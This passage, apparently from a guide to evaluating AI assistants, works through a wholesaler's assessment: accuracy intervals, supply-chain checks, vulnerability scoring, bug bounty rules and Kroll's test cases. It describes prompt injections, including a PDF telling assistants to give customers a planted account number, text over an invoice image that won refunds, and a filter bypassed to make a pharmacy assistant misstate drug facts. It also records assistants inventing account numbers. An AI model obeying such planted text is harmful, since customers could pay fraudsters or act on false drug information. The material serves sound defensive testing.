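(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

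With *r* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. The wholesaler had decided to accept a rate only if the top of the interval was below 3%, which allows at most five errors in 400 answers. The assistant fails clearly, because even the bottom of its interval is above 3%.

Unlike the injection result, this one can serve as a forecast, because customers don't search for questions the assistant gets wrong. The forecast holds only while they keep asking similar questions. If the wholesaler starts selling abroad next month, its customers will ask about currencies and customs forms that hardly appear in last year's emails.

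The 5% also combines errors of very different importance. Most of the 20 errors concern delivery times or returns, but three of the 100 answers about payment gave wrong account numbers. Three in 100 gives a much wider interval, from about 1% to 8.5%. At 2,000 payment questions a year, that would mean about 20 to 170 wrong account numbers. The assessors could narrow the range by asking more payment questions, but the wholesaler doesn't need a more precise figure to know that it should check account numbers against the ledger.

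The interval would have been wrong if the assessors had asked 40 questions ten times each and treated the results as 400 separate answers. If the assistant made the same mistake each time it saw a question, 20 errors would come from just two of the 40 questions, and the interval would be about 1.4% to 16.5%. Repeating questions is the right way to find errors that recur, but asking 400 different questions gives a better estimate of how often customers get a wrong answer.

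### A component list from 1 December

The 214 components in the supply-chain test are packages, build tools and one small downloaded model that ranks search results. On 1 December, all 214 match the approved versions and hashes. This result needs no confidence interval because the assessors checked every listed component instead of a sample.

The main limit of this result is that the verified list is out of date by the next morning. At two o'clock, the overnight update replaces three packages. One of the replacements is the assessors' harmless test update, which nobody at the wholesaler had approved. The assistant therefore fails the supply-chain test, although every component passed inspection the day before. The list is still useful as a record of what was running on 1 December.

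A match also does not rule out poisoning. The ranking model has a valid signature, but it would have one even if its publisher had trained it on poisoned data. The assistant's main language model runs on its supplier's servers, so the assessors have no file to check and can only record the version name the supplier reports.

### Why one score misleads

A single average for the board would be misleading. The assistant resisted 100% of injection attempts, 100% of components matched and 95% of answers were right. The average is 98.3%, which sounds excellent even though the assistant failed two of its three tests.

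The percentages measure different things. The injection figure is a share of the attacks that the assessors chose, the component figure is a share of the components listed on one day, and the accuracy figure estimates what ordinary customers will receive. Pooling the raw counts, which gives 894 passes out of 914, or 97.8%, would be no better. The wholesaler could raise this to 98.4% by adding 300 harmless packages to its software, even though each one could be tampered with later.

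An average also lets a good result offset a bad one, which doesn't happen in practice. If a thief's code is changing account numbers in outgoing emails, it doesn't help that the model wrote them correctly. A board that wants a short summary could get a list of the failed criteria, each with an owner and a date for the fix.

### Scoring the findings

Assessors usually score the severity of a software flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the formula behind EchoLeak's two ratings. In version 3.1, part of the score measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

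exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has only a few permitted values. A stranger's email arrives over the network (0.85), requires no special conditions (0.77), and needs no account (0.85) and no action by the victim (0.85), which gives 3.9, the maximum. Almost any injection by email gets the same score, whether it works every second time or once in 10,000 attempts, because the formula doesn't include a success rate. This may help explain why Bahar and Wazan, cited in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), found that CVSS 3.1 distinguishes poorly between individual attacks on language models.

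Nagaraja and Bahsi propose scoring the whole path of an attack. They divide it into what an attacker needs beforehand, the attack itself and the final harm, then calculate how much harder each defence makes it to complete the path. In their model of a healthcare assistant, many threats passed through a few shared points, where one defence could block several of them. The wholesaler's outgoing email is such a point. Their results come from a model rather than attacks on a working system, so they are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting incidents.

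OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, kenhuangus says it adds measures for things like an agent's autonomy and the manipulation of its goals. According to the security company Spektion, it combines a CVSS 4.0 base score with a score for the agent's own risks, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing defences. It had reached only version 0.8 by mid-2026. Assessors who use it should also report the version and the CVSS score, so readers can see how much the newer parts changed the result.

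CVSS metrics describe how an attacker gets in, so they don't fit an account number that the assistant invented without any attack. An assessor could still fill in the form, but the score would describe an imaginary attack. Reporting how often the error happens and what harm it causes is more informative.

Classification raises a similar problem. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for each of the wholesaler's main findings, although Singh and colleagues found no entry for misinformation. The entries describe what the developers failed to do, so the entry for the third finding covers the missing check, not the false answer.

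| Finding | CWE entry |
|---|---|
| The assistant can treat a stranger's text as an instruction | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting |
| The build installs updates that nobody has verified | CWE-494, download of code without integrity check |
| The assistant sends account numbers that nothing has checked | CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output |

A CWE entry describes a type of weakness, whereas a CVE number identifies one vulnerability in one product. The wholesaler's findings wouldn't normally get CVE numbers, because nobody else uses its assistant. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number even though customers had nothing to install. A tampered release of a widely used program can also get one, as the backdoored versions of the compression tool xz did in 2024 (CVE-2024-3094). A false answer alone is unlikely to get one because it doesn't break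 a security rule, but a product that lets unchecked answers trigger payments might.

### Which failures earn a reward

Companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws have mostly excluded false answers. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it left out the content of models' responses, including hallucinations, because these aren't discrete bugs that can be fixed directly. Google gave a related reason when it opened a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025, saying that improving what a model writes takes long study of many users' reports, which doesn't suit prompt rewards for individual researchers. Under its Copilot rules, Microsoft has also directed reports of inaccurate answers to its ordinary feedback channel.

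Whether a prompt injection qualifies depends on its effect. Google's programme covers attacks that make a product take an unauthorised action or leak somebody's data, but not prompts that merely make a model write something it shouldn't. Microsoft has similarly excluded injections that affect only the person who typed them. Under either approach, the stranger's email to the wholesaler would be much more likely to qualify than a customer's prompt that only changes how the assistant talks to them.

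Supply-chain flaws can qualify too, usually under broader programmes. Since 2022 Google has paid for reports of flaws that could let someone tamper with its open-source projects, and in December 2025 Microsoft extended its rewards to critical flaws in third-party code that affect its online services. Companies often revise these terms, so researchers should read the current ones before testing.

The reasons for excluding hallucinations make sense for a company that sells a general-purpose model, since it could receive millions of reports of wrong answers. They don't apply as well to the wholesaler, which can fix its worst false answers with one check against the ledger.

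### What testing firms find

Kroll, a consulting firm that sells security testing, completed more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI in 2025. Its *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the firm's assessments "frequently discovered a prompt injection vulnerability". The report doesn't give the share of systems affected or the number of clients that repaired the flaw, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

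A retailer's system read photographs of receipts and issued refunds automatically, passing doubtful cases to a person. When the testers placed text over the image of an invoice, the system approved the refund immediately. A health-insurance assistant could produce personalised guidance containing malicious code, which an attacker might have used to steal health data.

A third client, an online pharmacy, had an assistant that answered questions from drug fact sheets and cited them. A filter screened the model's input for injection attempts, but Kroll's testers got past it and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs. Someone who saw only the answer would probably have called it a hallucination and might have recommended better retrieval, although the assistant already used retrieval and citations.

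Kroll has a commercial interest in companies believing they need testing, and it presumably picked cases that would interest new clients. Its clients aren't a random sample of companies. Some may have hired it because they were already worried, and others may be more careful than most. Kroll uses OWASP's Top 10 as a baseline, but none of the cases it describes involves a tampered package or a false answer that arose without an attack. That's probably because of what clients hire Kroll to look for, and it isn't evidence that these two failures are rare.

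### A wrong account number with two possible causes

The wholesaler's assessors had the opposite problem to the pharmacy's. In the accuracy test, one customer asked how to pay in dollars. The wholesaler has no dollar account, but the assistant gave an account number that isn't in the ledger. The assessors marked this number as a hallucination, as they did the invented euro number.

The saved search results include a PDF that an unknown sender attached to an email weeks before the assessment. It contains the same account number and an instruction for any assistant to give that number to customers who ask about dollars. A model is very unlikely to invent the same long number by chance, so the number probably came from the PDF. But the assistant may have either followed the instruction or repeated a false statement, and a filter for instructions wouldn't catch a false statement.

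The assessors can find out by changing the document and asking the question again. First they remove the PDF. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that a deleted document is gone from the search index and any cache, because otherwise the assistant may keep reading it. Removing the PDF can also let another document into the search results and change the answer for an unrelated reason, so the assessors replace the original with a harmless PDF on the same subject and confirm that the search returns it. In a third version, they keep the false number but remove the instruction. They run the question 50 times with each version and leave the model, its instructions and all other documents unchanged.

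| PDF in the search results | Gave the planted number | Invented another number | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 1 | 8 |
| Harmless replacement | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| False number, no instruction | 6 | 3 | 41 |

With the original PDF, the planted number appears in 41 of 50 replies (82%). Without the PDF, it appears in none of 50, which puts the upper bound on its rate at about 6%. The document therefore caused the false answer. Removing only the instruction cuts the count from 41 to 6, so the instruction caused most of the false replies. The main label should be prompt injection, with the wrong account number as its result. If removing the instruction had made little difference, the finding would have been a planted false statement that the assistant repeated without being instructed to.

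In the second row, the assistant invented an account number four times in 50 even though the search results contained nothing hostile. Deleting the stranger's PDF won't fix that, so the assessors report the hallucination as a separate finding, with its own evidence and owner.

The assessors also have to correct their earlier results. Customers would still have received 20 wrong answers in 400, but only 19 now count as possible hallucinations. The result of 300 failed injections is still valid, but only for text in the body of an email. The stranger had used an attachment, the one route the assessors had listed as untested, and it worked in four runs out of five.
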